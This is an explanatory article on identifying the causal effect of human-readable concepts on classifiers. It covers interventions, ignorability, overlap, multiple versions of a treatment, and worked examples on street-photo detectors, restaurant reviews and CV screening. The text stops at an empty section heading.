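# Identifying the effect of a concept on a classifier: well-defined interventions, ignorability and overlap

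## What a concept effect is and what must hold to estimate it

A concept effect is how much a classifier's output would change, on average, if a human-readable property of its inputs, called a concept, changed. For example, the classifier might estimate the probability that a photograph shows a bicycle, and the concept might be the presence of a car. Or the classifier might predict a star rating from a restaurant review, and the concept might be the rudeness of the waiter. An auditor checking a hiring model needs to know whether a different gender on the CV would change the score. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), describes a medical centre whose diagnostic classifier loses accuracy on records from new hospitals. The centre would like to know whether the prediction changes when the hospital changes but the patient's condition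 does not.

These are questions about what would happen under a change. A table of inputs, concept labels and classifier outputs directly shows only how outputs differ between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical bicycle detector for which this difference is far from the effect of a change. Cars and bicycles correlate at 0.8 in its training images, but the images are varied enough that the detector has learned not to rely on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures therefore hardly changes the score for "bicycle". Pictures with cars still have a higher average score because more of them contain bicycles, so an explanation method that works from correlations will wrongly name the car as a reason for the classification.

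### From concept to input to output

To say precisely what "would change" means, Goyal and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a list of equations, each of which describes how some mechanism produces a variable from its causes. Write C for the concept of interest, C1 to Ck for all the other concepts, I for the input and f for the classifier. The model is then

(C, C1, …, Ck) = h(εC)

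I = g(C, C1, …, Ck, εI)

output = f(I)

The function h determines which concepts occur together in the world, such as cars with bicycles. The function g generates an image or text from a set of concept values. The terms εC and εI represent chance and are assumed to be independent of each other. The last equation depends only on the input I, so a concept can affect the output only through the input.

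A concept such as "car" can be treated as a cause of a picture. The idea comes from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which a person's intention to write a 7 produces a movement of the hand, and the movement produces the image. Goyal and colleagues extend this to street scenes, where the objects present, the light, the angle and the camera together produce the pixels. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, applies the same scheme to text. A diner's experience determines four concepts (the quality of the food, service, ambiance and noise level), these shape the review, and a model turns the review into scores for each rating. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 real reviews to alter one concept at a time, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

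The generating process g can include a language model instead of a human writer. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) draw concept values from an explicit model and have a language model write the CV or patient report that expresses them.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, draw the arrows differently, treating a concept as a function of the pixels that summarises what the image contains. They assume only that the classifier's output cannot cause the image's content, and try to learn the remaining causal structure from annotated images. Properties missing from the annotations can make a concept and the output move together even when the concept does not cause the output, so the warning about the bicycle detector applies in their set-up too. Goyal and colleagues' version has the advantage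 of an obvious place to intervene, since one can change C before g runs.

### Setting a concept and observing it

The notation for such an intervention is Judea Pearl's do-operator. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain it, do(C = 1) means removing the equation that normally determines C, putting the constant 1 in its place, and leaving every other equation alone. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, compares the average output under two such replacements:

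CaCE = E( f(I) | do(C = 1) ) − E( f(I) | do(C = 0) )

where E stands for the average. Goyal and colleagues attach a subscript g to both averages, and the subscript matters. If g is the natural process behind street photographs, setting "car" to 1 means whatever it takes for a car to be in the street when someone takes the picture. If g is a program that pastes a fixed cut-out of a car onto an existing photograph, setting "car" to 1 means running that program. The same classifier can have a different CaCE under each process, and it makes little sense to speak of the effect of cars on a classifier until someone has named the process. The definition also presupposes that one concept can change while the rest stay put. Goyal and colleagues concede that this may fail, for instance when concepts exclude each other.

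If a concept has more than two values, the analyst has to name which two to compare, such as "good service" and "service not mentioned". If a classifier has several classes, the effect is a list of numbers, one per class.

The plain difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, has the same form without the do:

plain difference = E( f(I) | C = 1 ) − E( f(I) | C = 0 )

One estimate is the average output for inputs that have the concept minus the average for inputs that lack it. Computing this requires no causal knowledge, but the result can differ from the concept's effect because the two groups usually differ in more than the concept. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins illustrate this with an invented family of twenty. Seven of the thirteen members who receive a heart transplant die, as do three of the seven who don't receive one. Transplants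 look harmful (7/13 against 3/7). Yet ten of the twenty would have died if everyone had received a transplant, and ten would have died if nobody had, so the average effect is zero. We would expect such a gap if the patients who received transplants were sicker to begin with.

For a classifier, the things that tend to accompany the concept correspond to the sicker patients. Roads, bicycles and daylight keep their overall frequencies under do(C = 1), but among images that happen to have C = 1, they appear as often as they usually do with cars. The plain difference therefore compares averages over images that differ both in the concept and in what accompanies it, and it was larger than the effect in nearly all of Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

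CaCE is an average, so it can be zero even when the concept has large effects on single inputs, if those effects cancel out. In the family of twenty, for example, the transplant would kill six people and save six others, so its average effect is zero. Abraham and colleagues therefore also define an individual effect, the change in output for one particular review when the concept changes and the evening at the restaurant stays the same. Data can sometimes identify the average effect when they cannot identify the individual effects, and the conditions below concern the average.

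### Three conditions and what each one is for

An analyst who has inputs with concept labels and classifier outputs, but cannot intervene, can determine the CaCE from these data only if it is identifiable. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, call a causal quantity identifiable under given assumptions if any two processes that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also give that quantity the same value. If the CaCE is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because processes with different effects fit the data equally well.

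Three conditions are together enough to estimate the CaCE. Let Y be the classifier's recorded output for an input, and let Y(c) be the output it would have given if the process that generated the input had set the concept to c. Every input has a Y(1) and a Y(0), and the CaCE is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0).

Consistency ties these hypothetical outputs to the recorded ones:

if C = c, then Y = Y(c)

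If a picture already contains a car, setting "car" to 1 must leave the classifier's output unchanged. This condition fails when one label covers versions with different effects. Feder and colleagues imagine a web forum that records whether a post has a female icon but not whether the icon is red or blue. If the colour affects how many likes a post gets, there is no single number of likes the post would have received with a female icon.

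Ignorability is about whether the inputs with the concept are comparable to the inputs without it:

Y(c) ⊥ C | Z, for c = 0 and c = 1

The symbol ⊥ stands for statistical independence, and Z for the adjustment variables, the other properties of the input that the analyst holds fixed. Among pictures with a road, for example, those with a car and those without must be alike in the outputs they would have given if all of them had contained a car, and also if none of them had. Goyal and colleagues' model satisfies this condition if Z includes every other concept, because once C1 to Ck are fixed, Y(c) varies only with εI, which is independent of whatever put a car in the scene. But a natural photograph contains a great many concepts, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all in most real cases.

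Overlap, also called positivity, requires that

0 < P(C = 1 | Z = z) < 1, for every value z that occurs

Some pictures with a road must contain a car and some must not, and the same goes for pictures without a road.

The proof that these conditions suffice takes three lines. Each sum runs over the values z of the adjustment variables.

1. E( Y(c) ) = Σ P(Z = z) · E( Y(c) | Z = z ). The overall average equals the averages within each level of Z, weighted by how common the level is. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.
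2. = Σ P(Z = z) · E( Y(c) | Z = z, C = c ). Ignorability allows the narrowing to inputs that already have C = c, because within a level of Z they are representative of the rest. Overlap guarantees that such inputs exist.
3. = Σ P(Z = z) · E( Y | Z = z, C = c ). Consistency allows the recorded output to replace the hypothetical one.

Feder and colleagues credit overlap to the last line, while an online text, *2.2 Identification*, credits it to the second. The second seems the better place, since that is where an average over possibly non-existent inputs first appears. Subtracting the result for c = 0 from the result for c = 1 gives

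CaCE = Σ P(Z = z) · { E( Y | Z = z, C = 1 ) − E( Y | Z = z, C = 0 ) }

This is the adjusted average. It no longer contains the do-operator, and every term on the right-hand side can be counted or averaged from the data. Wang and colleagues write the plain difference in a matching form. It uses the same within-level averages, but weights the first term by how often each level occurs among inputs with the concept, and the second by how often it occurs among inputs without it. The adjusted average uses the same weights for both terms.

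Without overlap, some term of the sum has no inputs to estimate it from, and with a few coarse adjustment variables the analyst will notice the empty cell. Without ignorability, the calculation still returns a number, but that number is not the effect. Stith and colleagues call ignorability untestable in practice, and a theorem in Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, helps explain why. The theorem covers any score for the importance of concepts that depends only on the observed data. For any generating process, Gat and colleagues construct a slightly altered one, with a hidden common cause added, and a classifier for which two concepts swap places in the true order of their effects. The observed data look the same under both processes, so the score ranks the concepts the same way and is wrong in one of the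 two cases. The adjusted average also depends only on the observed data, so calling it an effect requires assuming that there is no such hidden cause. Gat and colleagues therefore start from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, that the analyst must supply.

### A known classifier and an unknown process

Everything so far applies equally to classifiers, drugs and job-training schemes, but they differ in which outcomes the analyst can observe. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody ever observes the other outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An analyst who had a photograph with a car and its counterpart without one could run the classifier on both, as many times as they liked, and calculate the difference. The output for one image also does not depend on which other images went through the model, whereas one person's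 vaccination can protect the neighbours. The difficulty with a classifier is that the analyst does not have the counterpart photograph to run it on.

That gap closes in two neighbouring problems. In the first, the features are themselves inputs, such as the columns of a table. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a function that returns the first of two binary inputs, in data where the two always agree. Observing the second input predicts the output perfectly, although changing it does nothing. The analyst can easily measure the second input's effect by typing a new value into its column and leaving the first alone. The only causal knowledge needed is that the program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues stress that they are describing a technical input/output system, so they need take no view on how the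 features relate outside the computer.

The other case lies inside the network. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a model in which every input passes through one internal vector per concept before reaching the output. The analyst can overwrite the vector for "has yellow belly" and compute what follows. Because the vectors are the only route to the output, no hidden factor can influence both a vector and the output, and ignorability between them holds by construction. Rountree and colleagues attribute the effects only to the model's internal concepts and make no claim about the effect of changing the input.

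A concept such as "car" has no column in the data and, in an ordinary classifier, no vector of its own, so the analyst cannot set it to 1 directly. The analyst knows f as a function of pixels or words, but the CaCE depends on f as a function of concepts, which is f combined with g. Knowing every weight in the network is not enough to determine the CaCE, because the weights contain no information about which pixels change when a car enters the scene or how often cars appear with roads.

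This point also matters for the do-operator's assumption that every equation except the replaced one stays the same. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in real systems, for example when giving a treatment also changes how the outcome is measured. For a frozen classifier, the assumption certainly holds for f, but it is much less certain for g, because a person who edits a photograph to add a car does not follow the process that naturally puts cars in photographs.

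If the analyst does control the generating process, they can toss a coin for each image, set the concept accordingly and compare averages. This randomization secures ignorability and overlap without any adjustment variables. Toker and colleagues also rerun their process with all the chance elements unchanged and the language model's own randomness switched off, which gives the individual effect exactly. Randomization does not secure consistency, however. Feder and colleagues point out that randomizing the forum's icons would not solve the problem if their colour mattered and nobody had recorded it.

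### A worked example: the car and the road

A small invented case makes the quantities concrete. A classifier scores street photographs, and its output is

0.2 + 0.1C + 0.5Z

where C is 1 if the picture contains a car and Z is 1 if it contains a road. Each appears in half of the images, but they tend to appear together: a road is present in 80% of the images with a car and in 20% of the images without one. That gives four kinds of image.

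| Car (C) | Road (Z) | Share of images | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose that cars and roads go together because of where photographers choose to stand, and that putting a car into a scene does not bring a road with it. Setting C then leaves roads in half of the images, whatever the value of C:

E( f(I) | do(C = 1) ) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

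E( f(I) | do(C = 0) ) = 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

The CaCE is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, the coefficient of C in the formula. For the plain difference the frequency of roads moves along with the cars:

E( f(I) | C = 1 ) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

E( f(I) | C = 0 ) = 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

The difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, four times the effect. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from roads, and equals their coefficient of 0.5 times the gap of 0.6 in how often they appear. More photographs would bring the estimate closer to 0.4, not to the true effect of 0.1.

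The surplus does not depend on the coefficient of C. If that coefficient were zero, the plain difference would still be 0.3, which is the same situation as with the bicycle detector. If it were −0.1, adding a car would lower the score, but the plain difference would be 0.2, which has the wrong sign.

All three conditions hold here with the road as the adjustment variable, so comparing images with the same value of Z gives 0.1 directly. They hold because the example makes convenient assumptions. All four kinds of image occur, and nothing besides the road both accompanies cars and affects the output. The formula also has a single term for "car", so a parked van, a distant taxi and a sports car filling the frame each add exactly 0.1.

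## Setting a concept that many different inputs can express

With most real classifiers, a distant taxi and a sports car filling the frame would change the score by different amounts. Text has the same problem. A reviewer can convey bad service by mentioning an hour's wait or by quoting an insult. Each such text is a realization of the concept, meaning an input that expresses a given value of it. The intervention do(C = 1) sets the concept to 1 but does not specify a realization. If the classifier scores the realizations differently, "the effect of bad service" could refer to several numbers.

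Epidemiologists met this problem first, mostly in an argument about body weight.

### Obesity, water and cholesterol

Many observational studies report that obesity strongly raises mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies do not specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they are comparing. A person can reach a BMI of 20 by exercising, eating less or having liposuction, and might live longer after one than after another, so there is no single answer to how long that person would live at a BMI of 20. Consistency, the condition that links recorded outcomes to hypothetical ones, fails because the hypothetical outcome is too vague. In their textbook, Hernán and Robins therefore split consistency into two parts. The analyst must specify in detail what setting the treatment means, and the versions of the treatment in the data must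 match that description.

In *Does water kill?* (2016), Hernán discusses how much detail is enough, using the London cholera epidemic of 1854 as his example. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of seminar slides on the article, makes the title question more specific step by step. The final version compares drinking a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, with no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts, to drinking only from other pumps. Hernán advises adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Presumably, the speed at which the water left the pump can stay unspecified because it made no difference to who died.

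Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with an invented numerical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In it, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it, and each is either low or high. The population shares below follow from their assumption that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
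|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 0.1 if the doctor does it with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The risk in the whole population is 0.484, so setting cholesterol to medium can lower or raise it. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the two combinations occur in a ratio of 12 to 32, which gives an average risk of about 0.61. An analyst who didn't know about HDL and LDL might report 0.61 as the risk at medium cholesterol, although neither combination gives that risk.

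Spirtes and Scheines accept three answers to the question of what medium cholesterol does: the whole range of possible risks, an average based on prior probabilities for the components, or "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one of the possible values without indicating that there are others. A randomized trial does this, because it measures the risk under whichever drug the investigators used, and its results don't show that another drug would have given a different answer.

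They then change the example so that both medium combinations give a 0.3 risk of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, however the doctor does it. But the model also includes another disease that depends only on HDL, and its probability is still 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the method. Whether an intervention is ambiguous therefore also depends on the outcome.

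### Replies to the demand for a well-defined intervention

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, thinks that Hernán and Taubman have confused a state with the means of bringing it about. For him, do(obesity = x) stands for a hypothetical minimal intervention in which nature sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone. Diets and exercise have side effects, which we can study by asking about do(diet) instead. Similarly, we can sensibly ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride, even though the pressure cannot change without a change in the volume, temperature or amount of gas. On this view, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, so it cannot fail.

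Pearl concedes that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a list of many factors would describe better, and that the probability of death depends on how someone loses weight. He also concedes that partly specified actions, such as painting a wall "red or blue", give a range of values instead of one unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

That last concession applies to most concepts. "Say that the service was bad" is like the red-or-blue instruction, because many sentences would satisfy it. Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause relies on the body responding to the state itself, however it came about. A classifier responds only to words or pixels, so setting "bad service" requires choosing the words. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the generating process g supplies the wording, so Pearl's operator gives a single CaCE if g is specified and a range of values if it isn't.

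Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, accept that it can be revealing to ask which intervention a causal claim refers to, but they object to requiring a precise answer for every causal claim. They argue that Hernán and Taubman's preferred interventions, such as an hour of strenuous exercise a day, are no more precise than obesity, because the hour could be spent running, boxing or playing rugby. There is also no obvious place to stop. To know whether "running" is well specified, we would need to know whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and then whether 100-metre and 200-metre sprints do. Sometimes the method also matters little. Drugs for high blood pressure work through quite different mechanisms, but lowering the pressure generally helps, whichever drug does it.

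VanderWeele, Hernán and two co-authors replied in a letter that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be one that people can carry out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to*, welcomed the clarification. They read the letter as allowing that obesity may be a cause, though one that current methods do not yet handle. They consider this close to their own position, which is that obesity is a cause and that broader approaches can already handle it. They still reject the stronger claim, which they find in Hernán and Taubman's article, that obesity has no effect of its own without a well-defined intervention. They also complain that nobody has properly explained what "well defined" means.

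VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined if the new value of the variable, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together entail one outcome, or one distribution of outcomes. The analyst needs to add detail only until this condition holds. In principle this ends the regress, because there is no need to distinguish 100-metre from 200-metre sprints if they have the same effect on mortality. The difficulty remains in practice in medicine, where finding out whether the effects are the same would take another study. With a frozen classifier, the analyst can find out whether different wordings have the same effect by running the classifier once on each.

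### Averaging over versions

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out what can be estimated when a treatment comes in several versions. For a concept, let Y(c, r) be the classifier's output when the concept has value c and realization r expresses it. The simplest case is version irrelevance:

Y(c, r) = Y(c, r′), for any two realizations r and r′ of the same value c

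Under this condition, the choice of realization does not affect the output, so Y(c) is a single number for each input and the do-notation is unambiguous. The condition depends on the outcome, as in the cholesterol example, so it can hold for one classifier and fail for another applied to the same texts.

If it fails, an average effect still exists. Let R(c) be the realization that an input would have received if its concept had been set to c. The overall effect is then

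E( Y(1, R(1)) ) − E( Y(0, R(0)) )

VanderWeele and Hernán's example is surgery by surgeons of unequal skill. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon may well want this average, and so may a health service that cannot send everyone to the best one. The analyst can estimate it without knowing who operated on whom. The usual adjusted average is enough if the analyst adjusts for everything that affects both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates, including variables that affect the outcome only through these two.

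Their numerical example has two surgeons and two health plans. The outcome occurs in 70% of the first surgeon's patients, 90% of the second's and 50% of people who have no surgery. Members of one plan are three times as likely to have surgery as members of the other, and they more often get the first surgeon. If everyone had surgery, 57% would go to the first surgeon, and the effect would be 0.286. Among the patients who actually have surgery, 64.5% go to the first surgeon, so the unadjusted difference between people who have surgery and people who don't is only 0.271. Adjusting for the health plan gives 0.286.

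The same bias can arise in reviews. Suppose customers of expensive restaurants complain about service more often than other customers, but in milder words. Mild wording is then more common among the actual complaints than it would be if every reviewer complained about service. The analyst has to adjust for the restaurant's price, even if price affects the text in no other way.

An analyst can also choose the distribution of versions. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One intervention moves everybody who falls short to exactly 30 minutes. Another gives each of them an amount drawn at random from people with similar characteristics who already exercise that much. Both satisfy "at least 30 minutes", but they can lead to different amounts of exercise. Similarly, setting "rude waiter" to 1 might mean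 the slightest rudeness an annotator would notice, or the rudeness of a typical complaint.

So far the treatment has come first and the version second, as when a doctor recommends surgery and the hospital then assigns a surgeon. Concept labels often arise in the opposite order. Someone writes a review, and an annotator later labels it "bad service". VanderWeele and Hernán also cover this case, using a study of 229 older adults in which loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, predicts later symptoms of depression. If a researcher splits the scale at 35, the adjusted difference between the lonely and the less lonely is 2.44 points on a 60-point depression scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the adjustment variables capture all confounding, this figure estimates the difference between the two arms of a hypothetical trial. Each participant would be given a loneliness level drawn at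 random from those of comparable people, above 35 in one arm and at or below 35 in the other. VanderWeele and Hernán acknowledge that nobody could realistically run this trial. A similar trial with reviews is at least conceivable, since an analyst can draw complaints at random from comparable reviews and put them into other texts.

An effect averaged over versions of a treatment is valid only for the mix of versions that produced it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of breastfeeding. "Started breastfeeding" covers mothers who stop early as well as mothers who continue for three months or more, so the estimated effect on a baby's weight applies only where the durations and feeding methods are distributed as they were in the study. Similarly, if a company moves a frozen classifier from one review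 site to another where people complain differently, the CaCE can change. Lundberg warns that when a treatment seems to affect some people more than others, they may have received different versions of it. If bad service seems to lower the score more for bars than for cafés, the reason may be that customers of bars complain more harshly.

### A worked example: complaints about a waiter

In this invented example, a classifier estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive. The reviews are identical except for one sentence about the waiter, which has one version for good service and three for bad service. The review with the good-service sentence gets a score of 0.80.

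| Sentence | Score | Change from good service |
|---|---|---|
| "The waiter was attentive." | 0.80 | – |
| "The waiter took an hour to bring the menus." | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| "The waiter called my mother an idiot." | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| "The waiter seemed a little distracted." | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Let C = 1 mean bad service. The CaCE is the weighted average score of the three complaints minus 0.80. Each complaint's weight is the probability that the generating process produces it when C is set to 1.

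An analyst who puts the complaints in a list and uses each equally often gets

(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.75) / 3 − 0.80 = 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25

On a review site where most complaints are about waiting, the weights might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2:

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.80 = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

A language model told to make the service sound appalling might choose the insult most of the time, with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1:

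0.1 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.80 = 0.375 − 0.80 = −0.425

The largest effect is more than twice the smallest, although the classifier, the concept and the rest of the review are the same. The three numbers are the CaCEs of three generating processes, so all of them are correct and a larger sample would not make them agree. Someone who knows the scores but not the weights can say only that the effect lies between −0.50 and −0.05.

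In this example, bad service always lowers the score. If the classifier misread a sarcastic complaint ("The waiter was unforgettable") and scored it 0.90, even the sign of the effect would depend on the weights, and a process that produced mostly sarcastic complaints would have a positive CaCE. VanderWeele and Hernán similarly warn that in medicine, "Treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions, and some versions of the control may be better than some versions of the treatment.

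### Testing whether the realization matters

An analyst can test version irrelevance directly, because a classifier can score every version of a review. The analyst writes many versions of the same concept value into each of a set of reviews, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and compares the scores within each review. The test should cover both values of the concept, since "good service" also has many versions. In the waiter example, the scores for bad service span 0.45, which is more than any of the three average effects, so no single number adequately describes the effect of bad service.

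Two realizations with clearly different scores are enough to refute irrelevance. Establishing it is harder, because there are endlessly many possible wordings, and testing fifty polite complaints doesn't show how the classifier scores sarcastic ones. But if the realizations are drawn from the generating process itself, the wordings that the test misses must be rare, and rare wordings have little effect on the average score. Suppose an analyst fixes a reference score in advance and draws 200 independent realizations, all of which score within 0.02 of it. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of the process's output falls outside that band. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can differ from the reference by at most about 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035. This bound applies only to the process tested, so a process that produces more sarcasm would need a separate test.

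The effect also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the review site only flags reviews that score below 0.5. The wait and the distraction are then equivalent, because only the insult leads to a flag. The effect of bad service on the share of flagged reviews is the weight of the insult: 0.33, 0.1 or 0.8 under the three processes. If the site lowers the threshold to 0.25, it flags none of the reviews, so the effect is zero regardless of the realization.

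When the test fails, the pattern of scores may suggest a better concept. A slow waiter and an abusive one arguably differ in what happened, not just in how the reviewer described it. Splitting "bad service" into "slow" and "abusive" might leave two concepts, each with wordings that score about the same. Hernán gives the same advice about water, but here the analyst can see when to stop. When no reasonable split works, it is best to report the average with its weights, next to the range across realizations. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* recommends something similar for a concept that is just as loose. Arguably no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense, so stating which contrasts an estimate combines may matter more than trying to remove all variation. Benchmark designers can avoid the issue by fixing the generating process themselves, though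 their results then apply to that process.

### Race and sex on a CV

In the waiter example, people can agree that all three sentences describe bad service and disagree only about how to weight them. When an auditor wants to know how an applicant's sex affects a hiring model, it is less clear which changes to the CV count as changing the applicant's sex. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a man's CV scores 0.70. Changing his first name to a woman's lowers the score to 0.69. Also changing the men's rugby team he captained to a women's team lowers it to 0.66, and adding a year of parental leave as well lowers it to 0.58. The effect of sex might be −0.01, −0.04 or −0.12, depending on which of these changes count.

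Some researchers doubt that such a question has an answer. Broadbent and colleagues quote VanderWeele and Robinson's view that there are "no reasonable hypothetical interventions when race itself is the exposure". But VanderWeele and Robinson accept the race that an employer perceives from a job application as a treatment, because an experimenter can change it. A hiring model's only input is the application, so this exception covers much of an auditor's work.

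Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to an effect such as career breaks treats sex as a separate trait of a person that causes the career break. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, sex is related to them roughly as total cholesterol is to HDL and LDL. Nobody can change the total while holding both components fixed, and someone who "changes sex" while holding career patterns fixed has removed part of the concept instead of isolating it. The CaCE requires changing sex while career breaks stay fixed, and on this account the two are not separate enough for that.

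Pearl, by contrast, counts sex as a cause because other things, such as hormones and height, respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues defend sentences that begin "If Jane had been a man". They say we can specify this change and imagine it well enough to reason about it, even though no one can make it. This answers the complaint that sex cannot be manipulated, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question of what else about Jane would have to be different for her to count as a man in the relevant sense.

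Sen and Wasow's *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) treats race as a bundle of elements, some of which can change or be varied in an experiment. It recommends studying the effect of one element at a time, or of exposure to a racial cue such as a name. This is easy to do for a hiring model. Every version of the CV is a definite text with a definite score, so the philosophical dispute does not affect the three numbers above, only whether one of them should be called "the effect of sex".

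An auditor can therefore safely report that a woman's name lowers the score by 0.01. Such a small effect does not rule out discrimination, because the model may still penalize parental leave heavily, and women may take more of it. The auditor cannot tell from the scores whether that penalty is part of the effect of sex or the effect of something else that accompanies it. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, deciding whether the penalty is discrimination requires judging what the category means and which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong.

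## Editing the input or rerunning the process that produced it

An auditor who has decided which words on a CV count as the applicant's sex must also decide what happens to the rest of the document when the sex is changed. One option is to edit the finished CV, changing the name and pronouns and leaving everything else alone. The other is to change the applicant's sex at the start of the process that produced the CV, let it influence whatever it would have influenced, such as education and work history, and write a new CV for the resulting person. Both interventions set the concept to the same value, but they can produce different texts and different scores.

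Goyal and colleagues' definition corresponds to the first option. In their model, one function produces all the concepts together, and the intervention then overwrites one of them while the others keep their values. Other causal models give each concept its own equation. In those models, do(C = 1) replaces only the equation for C, and every concept that depends on C takes a new value. Statisticians call the resulting change in the output the total effect. The change when the dependent concepts are held fixed is a direct effect, and the concepts that transmit the rest of the effect are mediators.

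### Two ways to change the sex on a CV

LIBERTy, the benchmark in which a language model writes texts from an explicit causal model, includes equations for this case. Toker and colleagues code each concept as a number: sex (G) is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, race (R) runs from 0 to 3, age group (A) from 0 to 2, and education (E) from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. Three of the equations are

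E = 0.4(R + A + G) + εE

W = 0.5A + 0.3E + εW

K = 0.15(E + W) + εK

where W is work experience, K is whether the applicant has certificates, and the ε terms are chance. Each result is rounded to the nearest permitted value. Sex appears only in the first equation, so it can reach experience and certificates only through education.

For a woman with R = 0, A = 1, εE = 0.8, εW = 0.5 and εK = 0, education is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she had been a man with the same chance terms, her education value would have been 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's. The difference carries over into the other two equations.

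| | Original CV | Edited CV | Rerun CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | Man | Man |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |

For about six in ten applicants, the extra 0.4 is too little to reach the next level of education, so the edited and rerun CVs have the same concept values. For the other four in ten, education rises by one level.

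Suppose a classifier's score is 0.3 + 0.02G + 0.1E, where G is 1 for men and 0 for women. Editing women's CVs into men's raises the score by 0.02. Rerunning the process that produced the CVs, with the sex changed, also raises E by about 0.4 on average, so the score rises by about 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the classifier subtracted 0.02 for men instead, the edit would lower the score by 0.02, favouring women, while the rerun would raise it by about 0.02 on average, favouring men.

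The edit shows whether the classifier reacts to an applicant's stated sex when the qualifications are the same. The rerun shows how the scores would differ if the applicants had been men from the start, including the effect of every advantage for men in the equations that generate the CV. An auditor looking for discrimination by the classifier will usually want the first number, and might want the second to see how far the classifier passes on earlier inequalities.

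Confusing an edit with a rerun can lead to wrong conclusions about a model. Toker and colleagues measure how strongly a classifier responds to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. For sex on a CV, GPT-4o's response is 0.208, while the equations imply 0.369 for the applicant's true quality rating. They suspect that post-training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic concepts. But these are responses to rerun CVs, in which sex affects the qualifications only through education, and GPT-4o also responds only half as strongly to education as the true rating does (0.679 against 1.357). A weak response to education could therefore explain much of the weak response to sex, however GPT-4o responds to names and pronouns. Conversely, a classifier that had learned the quality equation perfectly would respond to a rerun but not to an edited name, because sex does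 not appear in that equation.

### How much the consequences can add

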